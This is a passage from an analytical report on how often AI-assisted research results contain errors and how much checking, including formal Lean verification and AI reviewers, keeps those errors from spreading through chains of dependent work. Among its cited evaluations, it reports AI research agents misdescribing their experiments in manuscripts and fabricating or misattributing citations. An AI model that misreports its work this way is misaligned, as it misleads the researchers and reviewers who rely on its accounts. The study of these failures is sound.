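| Edge case: clear intent, literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last figure represents two papers out of 137. At the earlier rate, about eight would have had a major error, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about 1%. So the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, since the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

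These are papers from arXiv at large, most of them presumably written by people, so the figures are a baseline for mathematics, not an error rate for AI-produced results. They are relevant to AI because more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using it by the second period. Gehrunger doesn't explain in the post how the team chose the papers or who verified the counterexamples. If the two samples covered different fields, that could account for part of the change.

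The method also catches only false theorems, because it works by finding counterexamples. It misses true theorems whose published proofs are wrong, so all of its figures are lower bounds on the share of papers with a broken proof.

Gehrunger gives two possible explanations for the drop. Authors may have started running their drafts through an AI model and fixing the errors it found. He thinks this is likely, and it matches what colleagues tell him. Or AI models may be worse at finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. The first explanation would mean that newer papers contain fewer errors, while the second would mean that the search now misses some of them.

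The baseline for machine-learning papers is very different because the definition of an error is broader. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to count objective mistakes in formulas, derivations, calculations, figures and tables. The checker found 5.9 mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 they reviewed, and at that rate about 4.9 of the 5.9 would be real. By this measure, nearly every published paper contains an error, including those written before agents could do research.

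### Experiments and literature reports

There is less evidence about AI-run experiments, and it is older. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) collects findings from other groups' evaluations. In one evaluation, 5 of 12 experiments proposed by Sakana's AI Scientist never ran because of coding errors. These failures are annoying but fairly safe, since they produce no results for later work to build on.

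Two of the system's other failures were worse because the code ran. One task was to train a model with fewer resources without losing accuracy. The agent's new training schedule raised accuracy but used more resources, and the manuscript presented this as improved training efficiency. Another task was to repeat a test with several settings. Later edits to the code left effectively one setting, but the paper still described the full range. In both cases, rerunning the code would reproduce the numbers, so a reader would have to compare the code with the text to find the problem.

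The AI Scientist has a reviewer module, but Rasheed and colleagues argue that it checks whether a paper is internally consistent, not whether the measurements fit the original goal. A reviewer that sees the same evidence as the writer tends to accept the writer's misunderstandings.

Synthesis, where an agent reads the literature and reports what it says, seems to be even less reliable. Rasheed and colleagues cite an evaluation of deep-research agents that found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. If each cited claim counts as a result someone could use, the error rate is 20% to 60%. The chemistry agent ChemCrow made the same kind of mistake, planning correct chemical syntheses but attributing the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

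References that don't exist are rarer. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found fabricated references in 2,810 of them (0.11%), including 246 with three or more. The rate of fabricated citations in 2025 was more than twelve times the 2023 rate. Maxim Topaz, a co-author of the study, calls the counts conservative.

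The 0.11% is a share of all 2.5 million papers, including those written without AI, so it is not an error rate for AI-written papers. Its rapid rise is more informative, and so is the journals' response. They had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and none of those actions dealt with the false references. The flagged papers include 79 systematic reviews, which researchers and doctors use as summaries of the evidence.

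Newer models cite sources better than older ones, but their citations are still often inadequate. In the October round of First Proof, referees judged the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 answers and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A wrong citation doesn't always invalidate the theorem, but it misleads anyone who uses citations to trace an error to its source.

### Fewer errors, and harder ones to find

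Error rates seem to fall with newer models. In First Proof, the failure rate was 80% in the February trials, 50% for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and 30% for GPT-6 Astra in October. If the rounds were comparable, the rate would be halving every five to six months, about as fast as output doubles in the running example.

These figures are only loosely comparable. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The longest proof the organisers accepted from problem setters also grew from five pages to eight, then twelve. If longer proofs mean harder problems, the models improved more than these figures suggest.

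The remaining errors may be harder to find because authors and labs increasingly run AI checks before they publish, and those checks remove the errors that AI models can detect. Suppose 6% of papers have a major error and every author runs a check that finds three quarters of these errors. After they fix those, about 1.5% of papers still have a major error, but a researcher who measures the error rate with the same check would get zero.

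*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test of how well eleven models could find 717 known issues in 200 papers. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of the issues but described only 42.0% exactly right, and it found every issue in just 92 of the papers. All eleven models missed the same 72 issues, or 10%.

The models were worst at finding overclaims, which are statements in the prose that go beyond what the mathematics supports. On average they found 35% of these, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. Overclaims matter in a dependency graph because the next author often takes a result from its summary without reading the proof.

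Individual cases support this, though they were reported by Liu, who helped develop OSVerify. Twelve rounds of AI checks with Claude and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft. In another project, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted. GPT-6 Pro repaired it and three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify then found a second error that again invalidated the proof.

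Checking also takes more work when correct proofs are hard to read. One June referee rated an answer essentially flawless but found its arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were difficult to check line by line. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. If this continues, e and the number of results a person can check per month could both fall.

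### Which of these are rates per step?

Few of these measurements fit the definition of e closely.

| Measurement | One unit is | Error rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LemmaBench*, February 2026 | a lemma | 70% | AI |
| Deep-research agents, in Rasheed and colleagues | a citation | 20–60% | other groups' evaluations |
| First Proof, two best systems, October 2026 | a proof | 10–30% | experts |
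| Nie and colleagues, any nontrivial mistake | a paper | 11 of 11 | AI, confirmed by experts |
| Nie and colleagues, main conclusion lost | a paper | 0 of 11 | AI, confirmed by experts |
| Proofs and Prompts, major errors | a paper | 1.5–6% | AI, then verified |

The first two rows are rates per step, and the last three are rates per finished paper. A First Proof answer is somewhere in between, because it would be a single point in a dependency graph but contains several smaller steps. If a proof rests on ten lemmas whose errors are independent, a failure rate of 10% to 30% per proof corresponds to about 1% to 3.5% per lemma. The 70% on *LemmaBench* is much higher because that model is older, and probably also because many of its lemmas are substantial theorems.

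For a mathematical result that a lab has screened before release, an error rate e of roughly 1% to 10% fits the evidence, counting only mistakes that ruin the result. The lower end relies on papers written mostly by people. For a single unscreened attempt at a hard problem, 30% to 50% is more realistic, even with strong models from 2026. Older systems' claims about what the literature says were wrong 20% to 60% of the time. The evidence on experiments is too thin to give a range.

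None of these measurements supports the 0.5% that the group with 1,000 results a month would need to return to its original share of unsound results, let alone the 0.06% needed for a two-day cycle with a six-month checking lag. When 8% of results get an end-to-end check, an e of 1% leaves 11% of new results in a long chain unsound, and an e of 10% leaves 58% unsound.

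## How much checking stops errors from spreading?

In the best-studied model of this problem, every error's consequences eventually disappear if people check at least six in seven new results and trace each one back through five earlier results. If they check fewer than one in four, some errors may keep spreading forever, no matter how far back each check goes. The group that produces 1,000 results a month checks 8% of them.

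We can't answer this question with the formula for the unsound share because it applies to a single chain, where one end-to-end check stops an error. Many results are used in several places, though, and a check on one branch leaves the error in the others.

### One wrong measurement in a growing tree

Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024), in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, credit the model to Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer, Mossel and Sudan. In it, results arrive one at a time and form a tree, and each new result goes through three steps.

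1. It attaches to one earlier result. The chance of choosing a particular result is proportional to one plus the number of results that already build on it, so popular results attract more users. Mathematicians call this preferential attachment.
2. With probability ε, its derivation is wrong. This is the error rate per step, written e in the earlier calculations.
3. With probability p, whoever adds the result also runs a check. They examine its derivation, then the derivation of the result beneath it, and so on for up to k levels. They stop at the first result that is wrongly derived or that someone has already marked as false. They then mark everything on the path between that result and the new one as false, and nobody builds on those results again.

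The model gives each result two labels. The first is "conditionally true" if the result follows correctly from the one beneath it and "conditionally false" if it doesn't, but nobody knows which until they check. The second label is public, and it stays "proclaimed true" unless a check changes it to "proclaimed false". The cost estimate in the solvent example is therefore conditionally true and proclaimed true, even though it is wrong.

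Suppose the column design and a storage guideline both rest on the wrong boiling point measurement, and the cost estimate rests on the column design. Only the measurement has a mistake of its own, but all four results are false. A new result builds on the measurement with probability 3/7, on the design with probability 2/7, and on the guideline and the estimate with probability 1/7 each.

First, someone writes a budget request based on the cost estimate. The sums are right and nobody runs a check, so there are now five false results.

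Next, an engineer specifies a pump for the column and runs a check with k = 2. The specification follows from the design, which follows from the measurement, but the measurement is wrong. The engineer marks all three as false.

The storage guideline, the cost estimate and the budget request all remain in use. If someone builds on the budget request and checks two levels back, they will find nothing wrong with the request or the estimate. They would need to check a third level to reach the design, which the engineer has already marked as false.

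Brandenberger and colleagues defend this assumption. Someone who finds an error in a paper may tell its author and a few others, but rarely has the time or means to contact everyone whose work depends on it, and no central agency does this for them.

### When errors die out

The simplest version of the model starts with one wrong result, and every later derivation is correct. The error dies out if people eventually mark everything that rests on it as false. It survives if some false result is always still in use. The four researchers proved three things about this version:

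- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, the error is certain to die out.
- If p is at most 1/4, the error survives with positive probability, whatever the depth of the checks.
- If k is 2, the error survives with positive probability for any p below 1.

Nobody has proved what happens when p is between 1/4 and 6/7 and the checks are deep. It is also unknown whether any p below 1 is enough when k is 3 or 4.

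"Positive probability" could mean a small chance or a large one. The first person to build on an error finds it with probability p, so at p = 0.08 at least 8% of errors are eliminated immediately. The theorems don't give the probability that the remaining errors survive.

Readers found errors in the original proofs, and the corrected version requires checks five levels deep instead of four. Brandenberger and colleagues wrote their paper before the correction and quote the four-level condition. Their own theorems seem to be unaffected, because their checks also cover whether the last result reached rests on something already marked as false, which makes them effectively one level deeper.

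### Why the thresholds are 6/7 and 1/4

The proof that errors die out groups connected false results that are still in use into fragments and gives each result a score. The score is one plus the number of results that build on the result, doubled for every step between it and the oldest result in its fragment. In the solvent example, the total score was 13 at the start and 25 after the budget request. The engineer's check then split the tree into two fragments and cut the total to 5.

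In general, removing the oldest result in a fragment moves everything else in it at least one step closer to the start of a new fragment, which at least halves its score. A new result that arrives without a successful check raises the score. If D is the total attachment weight in a fragment (one plus the number of users, summed over its results), the average increase is at most 3/D of the fragment's score. In a large fragment, the chance that a new result lands close enough to the oldest one and runs a check is at least p(2k − 3)/D. The score therefore falls on average if

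p(2k − 3) ≥ 6

With k = 5, this gives p ≥ 6/7. A score must eventually reach zero if it falls on average, can't go below zero and always changes by at least 1 until it gets there.

Deeper checks don't lower this threshold. In a fragment with fewer than k results, every check already reaches the oldest one, and the score falls on average only if p/2 ≥ 3(1 − p), which again requires p ≥ 6/7. Checking ten levels back instead of five would make large fragments easier to clear, but small ones would still need the same p.

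The proof that errors can survive uses a different count, which adds the number of fragments to the number of tips, meaning results that nobody has built on yet. (A fragment with only one result counts once.) A new result attaches to a tip less than half of the time. Otherwise it becomes an additional tip, unless someone runs a check. A successful check removes at most one fragment and one tip from the count. The count therefore changes on average by more than

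1/2 − 2p

This is positive when p is below 1/4, and a count that tends to rise and can fall only a little at a time has some chance of never reaching zero. The formula doesn't include depth because even a check that goes all the way back to the first error clears only one path and leaves the side branches in place.

Checks two levels deep fail for another reason. Suppose only one result, the column design, rests directly on the wrong measurement. A check can reach the measurement only if it starts from a new result that attaches directly to the design. Until then, everything above the design can grow freely, and by the time a check reaches the measurement, the tree may contain many other places that are just as hard to reach. The wait for a direct attachment varies so much that its expected length is infinite, which is enough to give the error a chance of surviving even if people check 99%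 of new results.

### Errors that keep arriving

AI agents keep making mistakes as they work. In a talk on *cumulative knowledge*, the speaker explains that no process can be expected to be free of errors, since every new result may introduce one. A guarantee can only concern the effects of each error. If the error rate ε is above zero, some wrong results will always be in use, but each one may eventually fall out of use.

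The thresholds barely change when new errors keep arriving. The figures in this table are our own calculations from the published conditions, assuming one parent per result and, for the last column, checks five levels deep.

| Error rate per step (ε) | Errors can survive if p is at most | Errors die out if p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One error, then none | 0.25 | 0.857 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.858 |
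| 10% | 0.28 | 0.866 |

Better agents therefore need almost as much checking as worse ones for every error to die out. In the first row, the agents never make another mistake, but the descendants of the one existing error can still spread forever if p is 0.08.

A lower error rate does reduce the number of false results. When p and k are high enough for errors to die out, the expected number of undetected false results is less than ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε) times the number of true ones. For example, if people check 90% of new results, an error rate of 10% leaves at most about 11 false results for every 1,000 true ones, and an error rate of 1% leaves about one. No theorem could improve this bound by more than a constant factor, because the newest errors will not have had time to be found.

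Below the threshold, this guarantee no longer holds. The share of false results may still be small, and may even fall while an error spreads. For example, one mistake might make 100 of a field's 10,000 results false, and later 300 of 100,000. The share would have dropped from 1% to 0.3%, but three times as many results would be false.

### Several parents, weaker checks and sabotage

Brandenberger and colleagues extended the model to results that rest on several earlier ones. They also allowed other rules for choosing what to build on, including one in which every earlier result is equally likely to be chosen. Errors still die out in all these cases if checks are frequent and deep enough.

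The proven threshold falls slightly with more parents. In the version with a single error and preferential attachment, the condition works out at p ≥ 0.79 for two parents and p ≥ 0.75 for three, with checks three levels deep under the more generous definition. Simulations covered one, two and five parents, with 20 runs of 2,000 new results per setting. The range of p and k that eliminated errors grew with the number of parents, and the boundary between survival and elimination seemed fairly sharp.

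This seems to contradict the earlier estimate that fields whose results rest on many others need to check a larger share. Part of the explanation is that each link to a parent in these simulations has its own chance p of starting a check, so a result with five parents can get up to five times as many checks as a result with one. The two calculations also measure different things, since the earlier one counted a result's unchecked ancestors and this one follows what happens to an error's descendants.

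Errors still survive when checks are too rare. Under preferential attachment, if each new result has m parents and one chance of being checked, with probability p, a single error can survive when p is at most 1/(2m + 2). This limit is 1/6 for two parents and 1/8 for three, and a check rate of 8% falls below it for up to five parents. The proof covers fewer cases when new errors keep arriving. With a check rate of 8% and an error rate of 1%, it covers one or two parents but not three.

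Errors can survive whenever p is below ε, however many parents each result has and however they are chosen. False results start from results that were wrongly derived or that rest directly on something marked as false. Each new result that builds on the affected part of the field adds such a starting point with probability ε(1 − p), when it is wrong and nobody checks it, and removes one with probability at most p(1 − ε), when it is right and its author runs a check. The difference is ε − p, so the number of starting points tends to grow when errors are more frequent than checks. For example, errors could survive in a group that checks 8% of its results if its error rate is 10%, one end of the range estimated for screened mathematics.

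Whether errors survive also depends on how people choose which results to build on. If they are equally likely to choose any earlier result, errors have so far been proved to survive only when p < ε, so no theorem shows that they survive when people check 8% of results and agents err 1% of the time. At the opposite extreme, if a result's appeal grows with the cube of the number of its users, an error can survive any amount of checking short of checking everything. All later work may build on one popular result more than k levels away from the mistake, where no check will reach it.

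The theorem on elimination also covers imperfect checks, with p multiplied by the share of wrong results that a check detects. A checker that catches 90% of errors would need to run on 95% of new results to reach an effective p of 6/7. One that catches 60%, about the rate OSVerify achieved in its developers' tests, gives an effective p of 0.6 even if it runs on everything, and nobody knows what happens at that value. The model also has no false alarms, whereas OSVerify's developers had to accept the rejection of 5% of correct proofs to reach that detection rate.

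Finally, a saboteur may add some of the results, choosing where to attach them and whether they are true. Errors still die out if sabotage is rare enough. With preferential attachment, one parent per result, p = 0.9 and ε = 1%, the published condition gives a limit of just under 5% sabotaged results. The limit is about 2% if each sabotaged result can attach to five others.

### A fixed number of checks

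p is constant in the theorems, but a group with a fixed number of checks can't keep it constant as output rises. In the illustrative example, the group does 80 checks a month, so p is 80 divided by monthly output when output is above 80.

| Results a month | p | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| 93 or fewer | 6/7 or more | Every error dies out |
| 100 | 0.8 | Nothing |
| 320 | 0.25 | Errors can survive |
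| 1,000 | 0.08 | Errors can survive |

The group with 100 results a month falls just short of the upper threshold. If its output doubles every six months, it reaches the lower one in about ten months. After that, better agents won't guarantee that errors die out unless the group also checks more.

The table is based on the generous assumption that a check five levels deep takes no more work than a check of one result. The deeper check involves examining up to six derivations, the new one and five beneath it. If the group can examine only 80 derivations a month, the upper threshold corresponds to about 16 results a month instead of 93. At 100 results a month, p would be 0.13, which is below 1/4.

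That version is probably too harsh, because the checkers in the model have no memory and keep re-examining popular results that have already been confirmed. A group with good records would examine each derivation only once. Checking 6/7 of new results to a depth of five takes up to 5.1 examinations per result. Checking every new result once, before anyone uses it, takes one examination per result and would let no errors through in this model.

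So a lab that decides for itself what to check has little reason to copy the checking rule in the theorem. The rule makes more sense for a scientific community where nobody can make everyone check their work. Brandenberger and colleagues keep p below 1 because some people will be lazy or malicious. For such a community, it is encouraging that errors still die out when one person in seven never checks anything, as long as the rest look far enough back.

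*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a project with p close to 1. Its author solved the problems with an AI system and set out to check every substantive claim against something external before building on it. The system's mistakes looked exactly like its correct output. Mistakes did the most damage when the author put off a check, because the contradiction then appeared far from its source. This is one person's account of one project, but it agrees with the model about where the damage comes from. The approach also limits the pace of the work to what one person can check.

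### Can rare, deep checks make up for it?

A theorem in the original paper seems to let a group that can't check often make up for it by checking thoroughly. If 12/(2k − 3) is at most p, then even when an error survives, no single fragment of false results is likely to contain more than a small part of the field. The largest fragment grows at most in proportion to t^0.55, where t is the total number of results, so if the field grew a hundredfold, its largest fragment would become at most about 13 times bigger.

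At p = 0.08, the condition requires k to be at least 77. Each check could then examine 77 earlier results, an average of about six per new result. A group that produces 1,000 results a month would have roughly 6,000 examinations to do each month, but it has the capacity for 80.

Checking would often take less work than this, because most chains have fewer than 77 levels. In the random tree, a typical result among 12,000 has about nine others beneath it, and preferential attachment makes trees shallower. Checking the whole chain would take about ten examinations, including the new result. The group would still need around 800 examinations a month, ten times what it can do. In a line of work with a two-day cycle, chains reach 180 results in a year, so a check could run the full 77 levels.

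The guarantee is also too weak to help a group of this size. The theorem's limit on the size of a fragment is t^0.55 times a constant that grows exponentially with k, and at k = 77 this constant is about 10^14. The limit is therefore larger than the whole field until the field has about 10^31 results. The real fragments might be much smaller, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

Rare, deep checks are also a poor use of effort in this model. Checking 6/7 of new results five levels back takes at most 4.3 examinations of earlier work per result, and errors die out. Checking a quarter of them 20 levels back takes up to five, and errors can survive. The 77-level scheme takes about six and doesn't guarantee that errors die out either. A group with a limited budget is better off checking more results than checking a few more deeply, at least once it can go back five levels.

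### Where the model departs from research

In the model, people check only when they add something new, so nobody audits old results separately. OpenAI seems to have done such an audit when it found the sign error in its October release. Audits would help most with errors far beneath the newest work, which checks made during new work rarely reach. The model also leaves out delays in checking, which would presumably make things worse.

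The most important assumption may be that finding an error clears only one path. OpenAI withdrew the dependent manuscripts along with the one that had the sign error, and the Ansatz system does the same whenever it revokes a claim. If every discovery removed the whole branch, checks with p = 0.08 that go back only one level would still eventually catch every error under preferential attachment. By a rough calculation made for this reference, half of the errors would disappear before more than a few dozen results depended on them. Removing whole branches requires a complete record of dependencies, which most fields lack.

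The model also assumes that every result that depends on an error is false and can't be repaired. Where many mistakes are harmless or easy to fix, the spread of false results would do less damage than the theorems suggest.

All of the thresholds are sufficient conditions, so the true boundary could be anywhere in the gap between them. They also describe only what happens in the long run. An error that is certain to die out might first affect thousands of results, and one that survives forever might stay in a little-used part of the field. The simulations covered 2,000 new results, which is two months of work for the faster group and twenty months for the slower one. The theorems don't estimate how many results will depend on an error after a year, which a lab would need to know to plan its next year.

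## Can checking be made to keep pace with output?

In the parts of mathematics that Lean can express, checking could keep pace with output for a while, because a program checks the proofs and people only have to read the statements. In other fields, the best AI reviewers find roughly 70% to 80% of the errors that researchers plant in papers. A group that still can't check everything can produce less or check the results that others rely on most.

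### What a Lean proof leaves for people to check

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof, so a referee doesn't have to read it line by line. It can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, so people still have to confirm that.

Even Flyspeck, a very careful formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about how densely spheres can fill space, did not establish exactly the intended theorem. The theorem limits the density inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 plus an error term c/r. The intended version has a single constant c for every arrangement of spheres, but the version the project proved allows a different c for each one. The two differ only in the order of "there is a constant" and "for every arrangement".

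*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes this case and measures how much reading remains for ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so a person needs to read only about 0.26% of the material. However, the statements rely on 218 definitions that come with the release instead of from mathlib, and a specialist who also reads Lean has to compare each one with its standard meaning. OpenAI's records list the release as reviewed by agents.

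One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture about infinite groups, was still in dispute four weeks later. A critic claimed that the groups in the construction lack a property the conjecture requires. But the Lean statement includes that property, and Lean would reject a lemma that didn't apply to the construction. The dispute should therefore depend on whether 22 local definitions mean what they should, and no specialist seems to have publicly vetted them.

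In May, by contrast, five mathematicians published a readable, checked version of another OpenAI result on the day the company announced it. Kallel and El Louadi think the difference lies in whether qualified people read the work. That is plausible, but they have only two cases, and the May argument may have been easier to follow.

Suppose that reading a statement takes a tenth of the time needed to check a whole proof. The group with 1,000 results a month could then check 800 instead of 80, and its checked share would rise from 0.08 to 0.8, the same as before it used agents. But if output doubles every six months, growth cancels a tenfold gain in about 20 months. (The calculations about this group remain illustrations with assumed numbers.)

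### Mistakes in formal statements

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audit all of them. In 11 of the 50, the audits found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed.

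In another seven cases, the published theorem was itself false as written because it left out an assumption. Nearly all of these slips were trivial. One theorem, for example, fails only for polynomials with no variables.

A mistake rate of 22% after careful human review is high, and other collections have similar problems. FormalConjectures, a repository mostly of open problems written in Lean, held 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misstatements. If each fix concerned a different statement, 14% were wrong at some point. Encouragingly, AI audits can find such mistakes. Nobody has reported another mistake in the 50 *Annals* statements since their release, though some may remain.

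*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used AI to compare 201 theorems in OpenAI's October repository with their descriptions in ordinary language. In its main example, the manuscript claims that a two-dimensional space with certain properties exists, but the Lean statement doesn't require the space to be two-dimensional. OpenAI had disclosed this in its notes, yet GPT-6 Astra reviewed the project with access to every file and reported that the statement matched the claim. The project has a Lean proof, but anyone who relies on the space being two-dimensional is relying on an unchecked claim.

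The main theorem of that project draws on 4,550 declarations, but only 24 of them determine what its statement means. Shen and colleagues built a tool that extracts those 24, so a reviewer doesn't have to search for them. People have not yet confirmed the discrepancies that the AI review suggested, so there is no error rate for the repository's statements.

### How many proofs can machines check?

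Since August 2026, anyone has been able to submit Lean proofs of the 50 *Annals* statements. By 2 October, the best system, Axiom Prover, had proved 40. A system using GPT-5.6 Sol had proved 34, and one using DeepSeek V4 had proved 33. The challenge was open, so the teams differed in computing budget, number of attempts, human help and access to the original papers. These theorems already had published proofs, so the scores don't measure whether the systems could have discovered the theorems, but checking requires the skill of turning a known argument into Lean.

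A bigger obstacle is that many theorems can't yet be stated in Lean. Browning and colleagues rated how hard it would be to state the main theorem of each of the 207 papers that the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026. They have not stated any of the 74 theorems in the two hardest categories. Mathlib still lacks basic definitions in areas such as symplectic geometry. The 40 proofs cover about 19% of the papers, and raising that share requires new definitions, each of which needs careful review.

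Successful projects can also be too large to read. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to formalise a famous link between number theory and a very large symmetry group. It warns that no single person can read and check all the formal files of such projects, and that producing proofs does not by itself give mathematicians something they can trust and reuse.

### A checked theorem can have an unchecked paper

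In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem and asked for the same argument in Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factorises this polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. This confirms the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

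Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's claimed proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. Another estimate in the paper differs from its Lean version in both its statement and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof therefore doesn't show the written proof is correct, though they don't claim the written proof is wrong.

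If the formal statement of the main theorem is right, the mismatch doesn't affect anyone who uses only that theorem, but it does affect someone who takes the lemma with m + 4 derivatives from the paper, because Lean has checked only a weaker version. Two of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October borrowed a construction from another manuscript in this way. A Lean proof that goes all the way down to the axioms verifies the theorem as formally stated, but not the paper's lemmas.

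Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often a translation of an ordinary paper fails.

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) describes one way an author might divide the work. It reports that AI agents from two companies found the proofs, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work, while the human author chose the questions, edited the text and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Most of the theorems cited from elsewhere enter the Lean code as assumptions. For results that depend on them, Lean checks only that the steps follow from those assumptions.

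### AI reviewers outside mathematics

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The errors ranged from a changed sign in a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. The reviewers also read clean copies of the papers. AI judges, helped by programs that redid calculations, decided which of the problems flagged in the clean copies were false alarms.

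| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False share of flags, astrophysics | False share of flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (several models and tools) | 71% | 77% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61% | 73% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61% | 64% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
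| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 12% | 11% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Zubeldia and colleagues developed Skepthical themselves. The false-alarm rates are shares of the flags a reviewer raised, so they don't show how often a sound paper gets a false alarm. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. The others were real problems in the original papers or unclear cases, and a person would have to read them all. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

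The reviewers were weakest on citations. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors because it always retrieves and reads the cited papers. Claude Code, which could have downloaded them but never did, found 27%.

A Skepthical review costs about $2.41, so the group could have all 1,000 of its monthly results reviewed for about $2,400 if each one were a short paper. The bigger constraint is that it is unclear how much these reviews would catch. The benchmark used specific planted errors that were visible in the text, and it did not test for missing controls or badly designed experiments. A paper that consistently reports 82 °C from a faulty thermometer would probably pass, because nothing in the text would reveal the fault. People also checked the AI judges' decisions on only one paper.

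If these detection rates carried over to real errors, reviewing every result would still not meet the proven threshold for stopping errors from spreading. A reviewer that catches 81% of errors gives an effective check rate of 0.81, slightly below the threshold of 6/7 (about 0.86).

### Checkers that share the producers' blind spots

The usual objection to AI checking is that a model may miss its own mistakes. Suppose agents get 5% of results wrong, and a fifth of those errors are undetectable by any copy of the model. AI checks can then reduce the error rate to 1% but no lower, however many are run. The checks may even do harm if people don't check a result themselves because it has passed.

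The evidence is mixed on whether combining reviewers catches more errors. In one test of eleven models on known issues in published papers, all eleven missed the same 10%. But Zubeldia and colleagues found that different reviewers often catch different errors. On the astrophysics papers, the correlation between the errors Skepthical caught and those Claude Code caught was only 0.27. At that correlation, the two together would find about 83% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. They would find 89% if their misses were independent.

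That correlation is for errors that a model planted on request, though. An agent that makes a mistake in its own research treats the wrong result as correct, and the benchmark doesn't show whether a similar model would accept it too.

A better approach is to use checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. A model's misconception doesn't affect whether the Lean kernel accepts a proof, or what a program gets when it recalculates a table. Opening the cited paper can show that a theorem isn't there, however plausible it sounds. These checks cover only part of what can go wrong, but for that part they avoid the blind spots that models share.

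People have blind spots too, and AI audits caught 11 mistakes in the *Annals* statements that mathematicians had missed. This seems a good reason to combine human and AI checks, but a weak reason to drop the human ones.

A group can also measure its AI checkers by having people recheck a random sample of the results they passed. If the group used all 80 of its monthly human checks this way and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of the passed results were wrong. After a year of samples without errors, that limit would fall to about 0.3%. This would leave no human checks for anything else, but the limit also applies to results that nobody rechecked, as long as the agents and the work don't change much during the year.

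### Checking what others rely on

If nobody builds on a result, an error in it doesn't make other results wrong. Nearly half of mathlib's theorems are not used elsewhere in the library, and many results in other fields probably go unused too. Leaving such results unchecked does little harm, as long as nobody bases a decision on them either.

Suppose a group produces ten results, A to J, in that order, and has time to check two. Later work uses D twelve times, H five times, F twice and B once, and never uses the other six. Each result has a 10% chance of being wrong.

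| Which two results get a check | Uses protected, out of 20 | Expected uses of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The first two produced (A and B) | 1 | 1.9 |
| Two at random | 4 on average | 1.6 |
| Any result about to be used a third time (D and H) | 13 | 0.7 |
| The two that will be used most (D and H) | 17 | 0.3 |

First come, first served is the worst rule here because its two checks go to A, which nobody uses, and B, which has one user. The last rule is the best but requires the group to know the future. The third needs no forecast, only a count of users, but by the time anyone checks D and H, two people have already built on each. If a check finds an error, the group has to tell the people who built on that result.

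The time each check takes also matters. If D took twelve days to check and H took one, the group should start with H, because checking H protects five uses per day of work and checking D protects only one.

The gain can be large when a few results attract most of the use. Suppose others use 300 of the results in the group that produces 1,000 a month, and the nth most used result gets 1/n as many uses as the most used one. The top 80 then account for 79% of all uses. If the group checks those 80 from end to end before anyone uses them, the chance that a new result builds on a checked one rises from 0.08 to 0.79. At an error rate of 5%, this lowers the unsound share of new results in long chains from 40% to 6%. Achieving the same reduction without changing which results are checked would require cutting the error rate tenfold. If the group's forecasts are poor and its checks cover only 40%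 of uses, the unsound share is about 12%.

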